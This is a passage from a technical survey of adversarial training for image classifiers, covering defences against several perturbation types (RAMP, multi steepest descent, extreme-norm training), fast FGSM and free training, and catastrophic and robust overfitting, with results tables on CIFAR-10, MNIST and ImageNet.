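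The starting network may account for part of this asymmetry. It already had ℓ∞ robustness to lose, and further ℓ∞ training only continued its earlier training. The fine-tuning runs also followed one another, so a gain in one run could be the recovery of robustness that an earlier run had destroyed. Three epochs may also be too few, because training on the attack named "pixel" reduced robustness even to that attack. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that robustness is unstable early in fine-tuning. The individual figures are therefore less reliable than the general pattern.

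*TaFD* (Xie, He and Fang, 2026) gives a reason why robustness to colour changes and robustness to norm-bounded changes should conflict. For small radii, the damage from an ℓ2 attack is proportional to the length of the input gradient g, while the damage from a colour attack depends only on the part of g that lies along the directions in which small colour changes move the image. To resist colour attacks, the network needs that part to be zero. But it must still respond to the direction u that distinguishes the classes, and if u lies partly along the colour directions, the rest of the gradient has to grow to compensate.

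For example, let u = (0.6, 0.8), let colour changes move the image along the first axis, and suppose the network's gradient g must satisfy g·u = 1. The shortest such gradient is u itself, with length 1. Complete resistance to colour changes requires the first entry of g to be zero, so the second must be 1.25. This makes the smallest possible damage from an ℓ2 attack 25% larger.

The argument only raises the gradient's minimum length, and a trained network's gradient may be far longer than that, which would leave room to reduce both kinds of damage. It also covers only small changes, while real colour attacks often make large ones. Still, the measurements fit the argument. On CIFAR-100, Xie and colleagues tested existing methods that train on several types of perturbation, using an ℓ∞ attack and ACE, which shifts an image's colours. One method kept 25.5% accuracy against the ℓ∞ attack but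 2.9% against ACE, and another kept 30.3% against ACE but 4.7% against the ℓ∞ attack. Norm-bounded attacks also mostly change an image's fine detail, while ACE shifts colour over broad areas.

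## 2019 to 2026: training on several perturbation types at once

In 2019, Tramèr and Boneh trained single networks on several perturbation types at once to see how much the types conflict. They found that one network can resist two types fairly well, though not as well as a network specialised for each type.

### Union accuracy and average accuracy

Union accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under every perturbation type, whereas average robust accuracy is the mean of the model's robust accuracies on the individual types.

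If a network withstands ℓ∞ attacks on the first three of four test images and rotations on the last three, its robust accuracy is 75% for each type and 75% on average. Its union accuracy, the share of images on which it withstands both types, is only 50%. Union accuracy cannot exceed the lowest single-type accuracy. It is more relevant to security than the average, because an attacker can pick whichever type works on a given image.

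Tramèr and Boneh compare union accuracy with an upper limit, which they get by training a separate network on each perturbation type and taking the lowest of the resulting accuracies. A single network would match this limit if it resisted each type as well as the network trained only on that type, and if its errors under the different types fell on the same images.

### Training on the worst attack or on all of them

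Both of their training methods run one attack per type on every image in the batch. "Max" training keeps only the altered version with the highest loss, while "avg" training keeps all the versions and averages their losses:

max: min over θ of E[ maxᵢ max over δ in Sᵢ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

avg: min over θ of E[ (1/n) Σᵢ max over δ in Sᵢ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The computation needed for training grows in proportion to the number of perturbation types. On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh used ten attack steps in ℓ∞ and twenty in ℓ1, so each weight update required thirty attack gradients instead of the ten needed for ℓ∞ alone.

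The ℓ1 attack needed a new design because the best ℓ1 step changes only one pixel value, which makes PGD slow. The new version changes a larger share of the values, those with the largest gradients, ranging from the top 0.5% to the top 20%. It picks this share at random for each attack because networks trained with a fixed share did not become robust to ℓ1 attacks in general.

With an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255 and an ℓ1 radius of 2000/255, max training gave 61.1% union accuracy and 91.2% clean accuracy, while avg training gave 59.4% and 91.1%. The ceiling for union accuracy was 66.2%, the ℓ1 accuracy of the network trained only on ℓ1. Both jointly trained networks reached 100% accuracy on the training set, so they had enough capacity to fit both attacks there, but they fell short of the ceiling on new images. This conflict is much milder than in the toy problems where no classifier can resist both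 types.

For ℓ∞ changes and rotations with shifts, max training reached 65.7% union accuracy, against a ceiling of 71.0%. Part of this gap may come from the training method. Rotating a CIFAR-10 image leaves black pixels at its edges, so a simple rule could send such images to the spatially trained network and all others to the ℓ∞-trained one. That would match the two networks' average accuracy of 76.8%, while avg training reached 73.0%.

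MNIST was harder, although its images are simpler. With radii of 0.3 in ℓ∞, 2 in ℓ2 and 10 in ℓ1, max training gave 97.2% clean accuracy and 52.4% union accuracy, against a ceiling of 71.8% for union accuracy. The network had learned the same threshold filters as the ℓ∞-trained one, which mask the gradients that gradient-based ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks use. Its accuracy was 75.7% under ℓ2 PGD but 59.7% under a gradient-free ℓ2 attack. As in FGSM training, the training loss had fallen partly because the attack had become less effective.

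### Attacks that mix types

Union accuracy assumes that the attacker uses one type per image. Tramèr and Boneh also tested an attacker who divides the budget, spending a fraction β on one type and 1 − β on the other. They attacked the networks from max training:

| Dataset and types | Union accuracy | Accuracy under mixed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | 61.1% | 58.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ and spatial | 65.7% | 56.0% |
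| MNIST, ℓ∞ and spatial | 83.8% | 62.6% |

Local linearity explains why mixing two norms adds so little. If the loss is linear near the image, an ℓ∞ attack of radius ε∞ gains A = ε∞‖g‖₁ and an ℓ1 attack of radius ε₁ gains B = ε₁ max|gᵢ|. Scaling either attack down reduces its gain in proportion, so the mixed attack gains

βA + (1 − β)B

which is never more than the larger of A and B. For the gradient (3, −1, 0.5, 0.1) and a radius of 0.1 in both norms, the pure attacks gain 0.46 and 0.30, and an equal mixture gains 0.38.

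A rotation does not scale in this way. In the toy problem from the previous section, the spatial attacker moves the reliable coordinate to one of N positions and puts a misleading weak coordinate in its place. The lowest of 49 weak coordinates lies on average about 2.2 standard deviations below their mean, and the lowest of 24 about 1.9. Halving the spatial budget therefore weakens the spatial attack only slightly, and the attacker can use the other half of the budget for ℓ∞ changes. Tramèr and Boneh proved that mixing the two is strictly stronger here even against a linear classifier, provided that the classifier gives the reliable coordinate the largest weight, all the weights are positive and N is more than 2.

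Mixing norms can also reduce accuracy far more than either norm alone when the classifier is far from linear. The toy classifier 3 · sign(x₁) + η · (sum of the weak coordinates) kept about two thirds of its accuracy under an ℓ∞ or an ℓ1 attack alone. A mixed attack can use a third of the ℓ1 budget to reverse x₁, which lowers the score by 6. It can then use two thirds of the ℓ∞ radius on the weak coordinates, which lowers the score by another 4. The average score falls from 7 to −3, and accuracy falls to about 7%. The small drop on CIFAR-10 is thus evidence that the trained network was close to linear over these distances.

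### One search across several norms

Max training runs a separate search in each norm and compares only the end points. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, combined the searches into one, which they call multi steepest descent:

1. Compute the input gradient at the current point.
2. From that point, take one step suited to each norm: the sign step for ℓ∞, a step along the gradient for ℓ2, and a step on a few of the largest coordinates for ℓ1.
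3. Return each of the three results to the ball of its own norm.
4. Compute the loss at all three, move to the one with the highest loss, and repeat.

The search can switch norms along the way, but its end point always lies in one of the balls. On CIFAR-10, the search took 50 gradients per weight update, plus three loss evaluations at each step. The paper's version of max training took 140 gradients per update.

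They trained an 18-layer residual network and tested it at radii of 0.03 in ℓ∞, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 12 in ℓ1:

| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union | Attack gradients per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% | 40 |
| Max | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% | 140 |
| Avg | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% | 140 |
| Multi steepest descent | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% | 50 |

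Multi steepest descent had 6.4 points higher union accuracy than avg training, but 3.5 points lower clean accuracy. Maini and colleagues tuned the older methods too, training them at an ℓ2 radius of 0.3 because this gave better results. At the two radii that Tramèr and Boneh used, multi steepest descent had a smaller lead over max training, with 63.2% union accuracy against 61.1% and 92.0% clean accuracy against 91.2%.

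On MNIST, with radii of 0.3, 2 and 10, the new method reached 58.4% union accuracy and 98.3% clean accuracy, compared with 42.1% and 98.6% for max training. It was also easier to tune. About 40% of the settings Maini and colleagues tried for it gave more than 50% union accuracy, while only 10% of the settings for max training gave more than 40%. The results also depended on the test, as the new method's MNIST network scored 65.2% union accuracy when they used fewer attacks and no random restarts.

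### Leaving out the middle norm

*RAMP* (Jiang and Singh, 2024) describes extreme-norm training, a scheme that Croce and Hein published in 2022. The scheme uses only ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks and picks one at random each time, so it takes about as much computation as training on a single type.

The linear approximation shows why this can work. Take a gradient g of ℓ2 length 1, so that an ℓ2 attack of radius ε₂ gains exactly ε₂. The other two attacks gain ε∞‖g‖₁ and ε₁ max|gᵢ|. Since ‖g‖₁ · max|gᵢ| is at least Σgᵢ² = 1, the product of these two gains is at least ε∞ε₁, and the larger gain is at least

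√(ε∞ε₁)

With an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 and an ℓ1 radius of 12, this is about 0.61. As long as the loss is close to linear, at least one of these two attacks therefore raises it more than an ℓ2 attack of the usual radius, 0.5.

At an ℓ2 radius of 1.5, the argument no longer applies. In Jiang and Singh's tests with that radius and the others unchanged, extreme-norm training reached 25.5% union accuracy, compared with 35.6% for max training. Its clean accuracy was higher, at 83.5% compared with 74.6%.

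### RAMP

Croce and Hein also used their scheme to fine-tune networks that were already robust in one norm. Jiang and Singh noticed that a single epoch of such fine-tuning destroyed much of an ℓ∞-trained network's ℓ∞ robustness. They designed their method, RAMP, to preserve that robustness.

RAMP first picks the two norms whose balls have the largest volume, which at the usual radii are ℓ∞ and ℓ1. For each batch it runs Auto-PGD in both norms and minimises

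L_max + λ · KL( p_∞ ‖ p₁ )

L_max is the loss on the more damaging of the two altered images, as in max training. The second term compares the network's predictions under the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks, p_∞ and p₁, only for images that the network classifies correctly under the ℓ∞ attack. It pulls p₁ towards p_∞ on those images.

For training from scratch, RAMP adds a step intended to protect clean accuracy. In each epoch, it also trains a copy of the network on unaltered images, starting from the same weights. For each layer, it then computes the cosine between this clean update and the adversarial update. If the cosine is positive, RAMP multiplies the clean update by it and averages the result with the adversarial update. Otherwise, it discards the clean update for that layer. On a ResNet-18, the extra training took six seconds per epoch, compared with 78 for standard adversarial training.

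The next table gives results for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with radii of 8/255, 0.5 and 12, tested with AutoAttack. Except for RAMP's accuracies and the training times, Jiang and Singh took all the figures from Croce and Hein. A dash means Jiang and Singh give no training time.

| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random type at a time | 83.9% | 40.7% | 68.0% | 54.0% | 40.4% | – |
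| Avg | 84.6% | 40.8% | 68.4% | 52.1% | 40.1% | – |
| Max | 80.4% | 45.7% | 66.0% | 48.6% | 44.0% | 219 |
| Multi steepest descent | 81.1% | 44.9% | 65.9% | 49.5% | 43.9% | – |
| Extreme-norm | 82.2% | 42.7% | 67.5% | 53.6% | 42.4% | 78 |
| RAMP, λ = 5 | 81.2% | 46.0% | 65.8% | 48.3% | 44.6% | 157 |
| RAMP, λ = 2 | 82.1% | 45.5% | 66.6% | 48.4% | 44.0% | 157 |

Multi steepest descent no longer beats max training here, so its large lead in 2020 was probably due in large part to how max training was run then. RAMP's lead over max training is no larger than the variation between repeated runs, which was about 0.6 points. RAMP's clearer advantages are that it takes less time and, with λ = 2, has 1.7 points higher clean accuracy at the same union accuracy.

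Fine-tuning saves far more time than any of these choices. Three epochs of RAMP on a network already trained against ℓ∞ attacks gave 43.1% union accuracy and 81.1% clean accuracy, close to the results of training from scratch for eighty epochs.

RAMP did better on ImageNet, where Jiang and Singh fine-tuned a robust transformer for one epoch with radii of 4/255, 2 and 255. Union accuracy was 29.1% with RAMP and 23.4% with extreme-norm training, but clean accuracy was lower with RAMP, at 66.0% compared with 68.4%. The epoch took about 23 hours with RAMP and 11 hours with extreme-norm training.

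### Why the radii matter

In every row of the CIFAR-10 table, union accuracy is within two points of ℓ∞ accuracy. At these radii, few images that withstand the ℓ∞ attack are misclassified under the others, so a method can raise its union accuracy by giving up some ℓ1 robustness to gain ℓ∞ robustness. When Jiang and Singh reduced the ℓ∞ radius to 2/255, union accuracy equalled ℓ1 accuracy for all three methods they tested. RAMP reached 59.1% union accuracy (86.3% clean), max training 56.4% (85.6% clean) and extreme-norm training 55.4% (87.2% clean). These union accuracies are higher than those in the table because the attack is weaker.

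Even within one norm, a ranking of defences may hold only at one radius. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, varied the radius ε in AutoAttack tests and found that 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved at least five places in the ℓ2 ranking. They recommend comparing defences by their whole curves of accuracy against ε.

### Weight statistics and bandit selection

In *S2O*, Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026) improved RAMP slightly by adding a penalty on correlations between the network's weights. They treat the weights as random variables and bound the gap between robustness on training and test images partly in terms of these correlations. Computing the correlations directly would take too much memory, so they estimate them from the activations entering the last layer, for both clean and attacked images.

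| Radii (ℓ∞, ℓ2, ℓ1) | Training | Clean | Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255, 0.5, 12 | RAMP | 86.3% | 59.1% |
| 2/255, 0.5, 12 | RAMP with the penalty | 87.1% | 59.9% |
| 8/255, 1.5, 12 | RAMP | 74.4% | 37.1% |
| 8/255, 1.5, 12 | RAMP with the penalty | 74.9% | 37.5% |

The gains in union accuracy are small enough that they could be due to chance, although clean accuracy also rose. The penalty made each epoch about 20% longer in training on a single norm.

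With many perturbation types, running every attack on every batch takes too long. Wang and colleagues, who measured the conflicts among 21 attacks, proposed using a bandit algorithm to choose one attack per batch. Bandit algorithms are designed for problems like that of a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and must divide the plays between the best machine so far and others that may be better.

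Here each attack is a machine, and its reward R has two parts. The first measures how quickly the loss under that attack has fallen over its recent uses. The second measures its effect on the other attacks. When the loss under another attack changes between two uses, the algorithm divides the credit or blame among the attacks used in between, in proportion to how often it used each. The score of an attack that it has used N times out of a total of T is

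exp(αR) + √(2 ln T / N)

The second term favours rarely used attacks. The algorithm picks each attack with probability proportional to this score times a weight. The weight was 6 for each of the three norm-bounded attacks and 1 for each of the others.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned an ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 network for ten epochs. The robust accuracies below are weighted averages over the 21 attacks, so they do not show how many images the network classifies correctly under every attack (the union accuracy). The times are averages over three datasets.

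| Fine-tuning | Clean | Weighted average robust accuracy | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.90% | 33.51% | 0 |
| Random choice | 84.62% | 51.41% | 2,387 |
| Random choice, favouring attacks that the network resists least | 83.56% | 51.50% | 2,391 |
| Avg | 84.56% | 51.46% | 47,241 |
| PCGrad | 84.44% | 52.07% | 47,824 |
| Bandit | 85.26% | 51.79% | 2,408 |

PCGrad computes the gradients for all the attacks and removes the parts that conflict. The bandit came close to PCGrad in a twentieth of the time, but so did choosing attacks at random. Lowering α from 10 to 1, which makes the reward matter much less, reduced the bandit's average only to 51.68%. On CIFAR-10, then, most of the benefit came from including all 21 attacks rather than from how they were chosen. The bandit helped more on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, where it averaged 57.76% with 93.86% clean accuracy,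 compared with 55.91% and 93.32% for random choice.

### Perturbation types not used in training

Maini and colleagues removed ℓ2 perturbations from multi steepest descent training on MNIST, and accuracy under ℓ2 PGD fell by only two percentage points. This is weak evidence that the model stayed robust to ℓ2 perturbations, because gradient attacks can badly overestimate robustness on MNIST.

Jiang and Singh ran a broader test on CIFAR-10 with wide residual networks, using six attacks that none of the networks had trained on: changes to at most nine pixels, fog, snow, Gabor noise, elastic deformation and JPEG changes. They also measured accuracy under common corruptions such as blur and noise, which no attacker has optimised.

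| Training | Six unseen attacks, average | Six unseen attacks, union | Common corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 46.9% | 12.8% | 78.2% |
| ℓ2 | 47.5% | 16.2% | 77.2% |
| ℓ∞ | 46.2% | 19.1% | 73.4% |
| Extreme-norm | 49.4% | 21.9% | 71.5% |
| Max | 49.6% | 24.4% | 71.0% |
| RAMP | 50.9% | 26.1% | 75.5% |

Training on several norms has a limited and uneven benefit against other attacks. RAMP reached 40.2% accuracy under the snow attack, compared with 32.9% for the best single-norm network, but only 40.5% under the fog attack, compared with 48.7% for the ℓ2-trained network. Nearly three quarters of the images were still misclassified under at least one of the six attacks. Training on ℓ1 or ℓ2 alone worked better against common corruptions than any of the combined methods.

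## 2019 to 2020: one-step training returns and catastrophic overfitting is identified

Researchers kept looking for faster methods because PGD training needs so much computation. In 2019, they found a way to get similar robustness on CIFAR-10 with little more computation than ordinary training. In 2020, others returned to training with FGSM, which had failed in 2017.

### Free adversarial training

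A single backward pass through the network can give both the weight gradient and the input gradient, but PGD training uses each pass for only one of them. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, used both:

1. Add the current perturbation δ to the batch and run one forward and one backward pass.
2. Update the weights with the weight gradient.
3. Move δ by ε in the direction of the input gradient's sign, and clip each entry to between −ε and ε.
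4. Repeat these steps on the same batch m times in total, then move to the next batch and keep δ as the starting point.

The repeats let the attack take several steps on each image. Shafahi and colleagues divided the number of epochs by m to keep the total computation constant. Unusually, the network always trains on a perturbation computed with slightly older weights, and each new batch starts with a perturbation made for other images.

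They trained wide CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 8/255 and tested them with twenty-step PGD:

| Training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.01% | 0.00% | 780 |
| Free, m = 2 | 91.45% | 33.92% | 816 |
| Free, m = 4 | 87.83% | 41.15% | 800 |
| Free, m = 8 | 85.96% | 46.82% | 785 |
| Free, m = 10 | 83.94% | 46.31% | 785 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 87.25% | 45.84% | 5,418 |

With m = 8, free training matched the robustness of PGD training in a seventh of the time, but its clean accuracy was slightly lower. It did less well on ImageNet at ε = 4/255. A ResNet-50 reached 60.2% clean and 31.8% robust accuracy after 50 hours on four GPUs, while two-step PGD training took 174 hours and reached 64.1% clean and 36.3% robust accuracy. The larger ResNet-152 nearly closed the gap in robustness, but it took 2.4 times as long to train as the ResNet-50, which used up most of the time saved.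 Researchers still use free training, for example to train the robust models in *Defense That Attacks* (2025).

### FGSM with a random start

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, asked why free training works when FGSM training does not, although both take full-sized sign steps. A perturbation left over from other images is unlikely to be a good starting point. They therefore guessed that the benefit came simply from starting somewhere other than the original image, and replaced the leftover perturbation with random noise:

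1. Draw each entry of the noise η uniformly between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the input gradient at x + η.
3. Move every coordinate by α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Clip every entry of the total change to between −ε and ε, and update the weights on the result.

In one formula, the perturbation is

δ = clip( η + α sign(∇L(θ, x + η, y)), −ε, ε )

For ε = 8/255, they recommend α = 10/255. Suppose the gradient is positive for some pixel value. If the noise has lowered that value by 5 brightness levels, the attack step leaves it 5 levels above the original. If the noise has raised it by 3, the step takes it to 13 levels above the original, and clipping brings it back to 8. About five eighths of the coordinates end at the limit.

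Tramèr and colleagues had already tried a random first step in 2017, but they moved every coordinate by exactly ε/2 and then took a gradient step of ε/2. Wong and colleagues compared this version with their own on MNIST at ε = 0.3, running each ten times. The older version averaged 34.6% robust accuracy with a standard deviation of 36 points, while the newer one averaged 86.2% with a standard deviation of less than one point.

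They then trained PreActResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The test attack was fifty-step PGD from ten random starting points:

| Training | Clean | PGD, 50 steps | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, no random start | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| FGSM, starting from the previous batch's perturbation | 86.02% | 42.37% | 12.2 |
| FGSM, random start, α = 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| FGSM, random start, α = 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
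| FGSM, random start, α = 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| Free, m = 8 | 78.38% | 46.18% | 20.9 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

Wong and colleagues' PGD-trained network, in the last row, was 4.6 percentage points more robust than their best FGSM-trained one. Their claim that random-start FGSM training is as effective as PGD training holds only when the comparison is with the 45.8% robust accuracy that Mądry and colleagues reported in 2017.

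The robustness was nevertheless real. Using an exact solver on small MNIST networks, Wong and colleagues proved that no perturbation of up to 0.1 could change the network's answer on 96.8% of test images for the FGSM-trained network and 96.7% for the PGD-trained one. On CIFAR-10, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, measured 42.8% accuracy under AutoAttack for networks trained with random-start FGSM.

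### Where the speed-up came from

Most of the reduction in training time had nothing to do with the attack. Wong and colleagues borrowed two techniques from DAWNBench, a competition for fast training. One is a cyclic learning rate, which rises steadily from zero to a maximum and falls back to zero, so that training needs far fewer epochs. The other is mixed-precision arithmetic, which does much of the calculation with 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones. They measured how long each method took to reach 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10:

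| Training | Epochs | Seconds per epoch | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 7 steps, original 2017 code | 205 | 1,456 | 4,966 |
| Free, original 2019 code | 205 | 198 | 674 |
| PGD, 7 steps, with both techniques | 10 | 105 | 17.5 |
| Free, with both techniques | 80 | 13 | 17.4 |
| Random-start FGSM, with both techniques | 15 | 25 | 6.3 |

Training time falls by a factor of nearly 800 from the first row to the last. The newer set-up speeds up PGD training by a factor of 284, and replacing PGD with FGSM adds only a factor of 2.8. An FGSM epoch takes a quarter as long as a PGD epoch, as expected with two gradients per update instead of eight, but FGSM needed 15 epochs instead of 10.

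Training for fewer epochs accounts for a factor of about 20 in the 284-fold speedup. The remaining factor of 14 comes from faster epochs, but low precision accounts for only part of it, because the original code also trained a different, wider network. On ImageNet, where the network stayed the same, mixed precision cut FGSM training time only from 14.6 to 12.1 hours.

Goodwin, Brown and Helus (2020), in *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations*, used neither technique and trained for 150 epochs with each attack. On CIFAR-10, seven-step training in the ℓ2 norm took 9.1 hours and one-step training took 2.9 hours. This suggests that the weaker attack by itself cuts training time by a factor of about three.

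The ImageNet results of Wong and colleagues also depended on a shorter schedule, with 15 epochs that began on shrunken images. Free training ran for 92 epochs and took 52 hours on the same machine:

| ε | Training | Clean | PGD, 50 steps | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Random-start FGSM | 60.90% | 43.43% | 12.1 |
| 2/255 | Free, m = 4 | 64.37% | 43.28% | 52.2 |
| 4/255 | Random-start FGSM | 55.45% | 30.18% | 12.1 |
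| 4/255 | Free, m = 4 | 60.42% | 31.08% | 52.2 |

FGSM training gave similar robustness but lost three to five points of clean accuracy. Wong and colleagues did not train an ImageNet network with PGD, so the nearest comparison is the two-step PGD network from Shafahi and colleagues, which was about six points more robust at 4/255 and nearly nine points more accurate on clean images than the FGSM network.

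### Catastrophic overfitting

Two of the FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 networks ended with 0.00% robust accuracy, one trained without a random start and the other with too large a step. Wong and colleagues followed runs like these epoch by epoch and found that the networks had been reasonably robust earlier in training, but then lost all their robustness to PGD within an epoch or two. They named this catastrophic overfitting and suggested that it was why earlier attempts at FGSM training had failed.

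Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded a typical collapse in a ResNet-18 trained with plain FGSM on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD suddenly fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, FGSM had been nearly as effective as PGD at raising the loss, and the average loss under PGD had never been more than 5% higher than under FGSM.

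The reliable sign of the collapse is accuracy near zero under PGD but high or rising under FGSM. Someone who monitors only FGSM, the training attack, would mistake the collapse for an improvement. Clean accuracy doesn't reveal the collapse either, since the collapsed networks in the CIFAR-10 comparison have 85% and 86%. Wong and colleagues checked for it at the end of each epoch by running five steps of PGD on one batch of training images, which takes very little time.

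Checking robust accuracy once per epoch can miss short collapses. Li, Jana and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*, tested networks trained with random-start FGSM every ten batches near the end of training. In a run that had looked successful, robust accuracy dropped suddenly and recovered within a few batches. In another run with the same recommended settings, it dropped around epoch 26 and never recovered.

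### Robust overfitting

Robust overfitting, the late decline in test robustness that ReBAT almost eliminated, is gradual and has a different cause from catastrophic overfitting. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained a wide CIFAR-10 network with ten-step PGD for 200 epochs. Robust test accuracy peaked at 56.8% soon after the first learning-rate cut at epoch 100, then fell to 48.6%. Meanwhile, robustness on the training images kept improving, and clean test accuracy rose from 86.1% to 86.6%. They named the effect and also found it on SVHN, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

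| | Catastrophic overfitting | Robust overfitting |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Within about an epoch | Over many epochs |
| Robust accuracy under PGD | Falls to nearly zero | Falls by several points on CIFAR-10 |
| Robustness on training images | Also lost | Keeps improving |
| Accuracy on test images under the training attack | Stays high or rises | Falls |
| How to detect it | Stronger attack on training images | Training attack on held-out images |

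When Rice and colleagues trained with random-start FGSM for 200 epochs, they saw both kinds of overfitting, depending on the step size. The recommended step size of 10/255 led to catastrophic overfitting. A step size of 7/255 avoided it, but robust accuracy still fell gradually from 46.3% to 40.2%.

### Why a random start was not enough

A random start helps only over a limited range of radii. On CIFAR-10, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that it raised the largest radius at which FGSM training works from 6/255 to 9/255. At 10/255, robust accuracy was zero. They also compared other methods with few attack steps, averaging five runs each and testing every network at its training radius:

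| Training | Clean, 8/255 | PGD, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | PGD, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.16% | 0.02% | 73.76% | 0.00% |
| Random-start FGSM | 84.32% | 45.10% | 72.18% | 0.00% |
| Free, m = 8 | 77.92% | 45.90% | 48.10% | 0.00% |
| PGD, 2 steps | 82.15% | 48.43% | 68.65% | 9.92% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 81.88% | 50.04% | 60.28% | 33.24% |

At 16/255, even two-step PGD training is unreliable. Its average of 9.92% has a standard deviation of 14 points, which suggests that only some runs collapsed. The radius at which training fails also depends on the dataset. On SVHN, random-start FGSM training already ended with 0.00% at 8/255, while ten-step PGD reached 52.08%.

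Longer training also brings on the collapse. Li and colleagues trained with random-start FGSM on CIFAR-10 using 25 random seeds and a 100-epoch schedule common in PGD training. Every run collapsed before epoch 70. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer*, trained for 200 epochs and saw plain FGSM collapse around epoch 30 and the random-start version around epoch 180. The timing therefore varies a lot with the details of training, and the 30-epoch schedule of Wong and colleagues was short enough that most runs finished before collapsing.

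The safe step size also shrinks relative to ε as ε grows. In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), which used a stepped learning rate instead of the cyclic one, random-start training at ε = 8/255 collapsed whenever α was larger than ε. At 16/255, it collapsed once α exceeded half of ε. Schwinn and colleagues found that the method is also sensitive to the network's architecture. Their Fashion-MNIST results showed that a model can pass a PGD check without being robust.

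ImageNet is an exception to this pattern, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that plain FGSM training did not collapse there at 2/255 or 4/255. The resulting networks were slightly more robust than those trained with a random start, with robust accuracy of 42.1% against 41.1% at 2/255 and 30.6% against 27.8% at 4/255. The random start was therefore probably unnecessary for the 2020 ImageNet results. At 6/255, the random-start network collapsed after about three epochs and ended at 0.1%, while the plain FGSM network kept 20.6%. Each run used only one random seed, so the reversal at 6/255 could be chance.

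### Early stopping

The simplest response to catastrophic overfitting is to stop training when the PGD check fails and keep the weights from before the collapse. With plain FGSM on CIFAR-10, this gave Wong and colleagues 38.86% robust accuracy instead of zero. But clean accuracy was only 71.14%, compared with 85.18% for the network that trained to the end and collapsed.

The loss arises because training has to stop when the network collapses. A network usually improves a great deal when the learning rate falls, so a collapse before then leaves it undertrained. Among the 25 runs by Li and colleagues, those that collapsed before the first learning-rate cut at epoch 50 produced worse networks. The runs that lasted longer beat the 30-epoch cyclic schedule, even though they also had to stop early.

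Early stopping sacrifices less accuracy against robust overfitting than against catastrophic overfitting, because in robust overfitting the best network appears after the learning rate has fallen. Rice and colleagues found that it raised the robust accuracy of ordinary PGD training to about the level published for TRADES. Since early stopping also helps multi-step training, it does not remove that method's advantage over one-step training. At 16/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion used the same early-stopping rule for both and got 22.24% robust accuracy from random-start FGSM and 30.65% from ten-step PGD.

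## 2020 to 2026: what causes catastrophic overfitting

Wong and colleagues suspected that catastrophic overfitting comes from too little variety in the training attack. Plain FGSM moves every pixel value by exactly ε, so its perturbations all lie at corners of the ℓ∞ cube, while a random start also produces perturbations inside it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this idea by making the perturbations in ten-step PGD training end at corners too. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, this version reached 50.6% robust accuracy, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training and 0.0% for FGSM. Training on corners is therefore harmless as long as the attack finds corners that raise the loss enough, and an explanation of catastrophic overfitting has to show why a single gradient step stops finding them.

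### The loss of local linearity

FGSM finds the worst corner if the input gradient is the same everywhere in the cube. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how close a network comes to this with gradient alignment:

E[ cos( ∇L(x), ∇L(x + η) ) ]

Here η is a random point in the cube, and the average is over images and random points. The value is 1 if the loss is linear inside the cube, and near 0 if the gradient at a nearby point is almost perpendicular to the gradient at the image.

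If all the entries of both gradients have about the same size, perpendicular gradients agree in sign on only about half the coordinates. Beyond the immediate neighbourhood of the image, a full step along the original signs then raises the loss through half the coordinates and lowers it through the other half, so the total barely changes. A different corner might raise the loss a lot, but the gradient at the image doesn't show which one.

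In the ResNet-18 that collapsed around epoch 23, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. At the same time, the FGSM and PGD perturbations stopped pointing in similar directions. Alignment was already 0.85 before the first weight update. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also proved that very wide one-layer networks with random weights have an alignment of at least 0.5.

The cause was clearest in a tiny network with one convolutional layer and four filters, which collapsed in the same way at ε = 10/255. One filter had turned into an edge detector that amplifies pixel-level noise. A little noise in the image then switched many ReLU units on or off, which changed the gradient. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, about its level before the collapse. In deep networks, no single filter could be identified as the cause.

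To test whether lost alignment causes the collapse or merely coincides with it, Andriushchenko and Flammarion added a penalty on low alignment to the FGSM loss. With this penalty, called GradAlign, training did not collapse at any radius up to 16/255, with five random seeds at each. It also did not collapse at 24/255 or 32/255.

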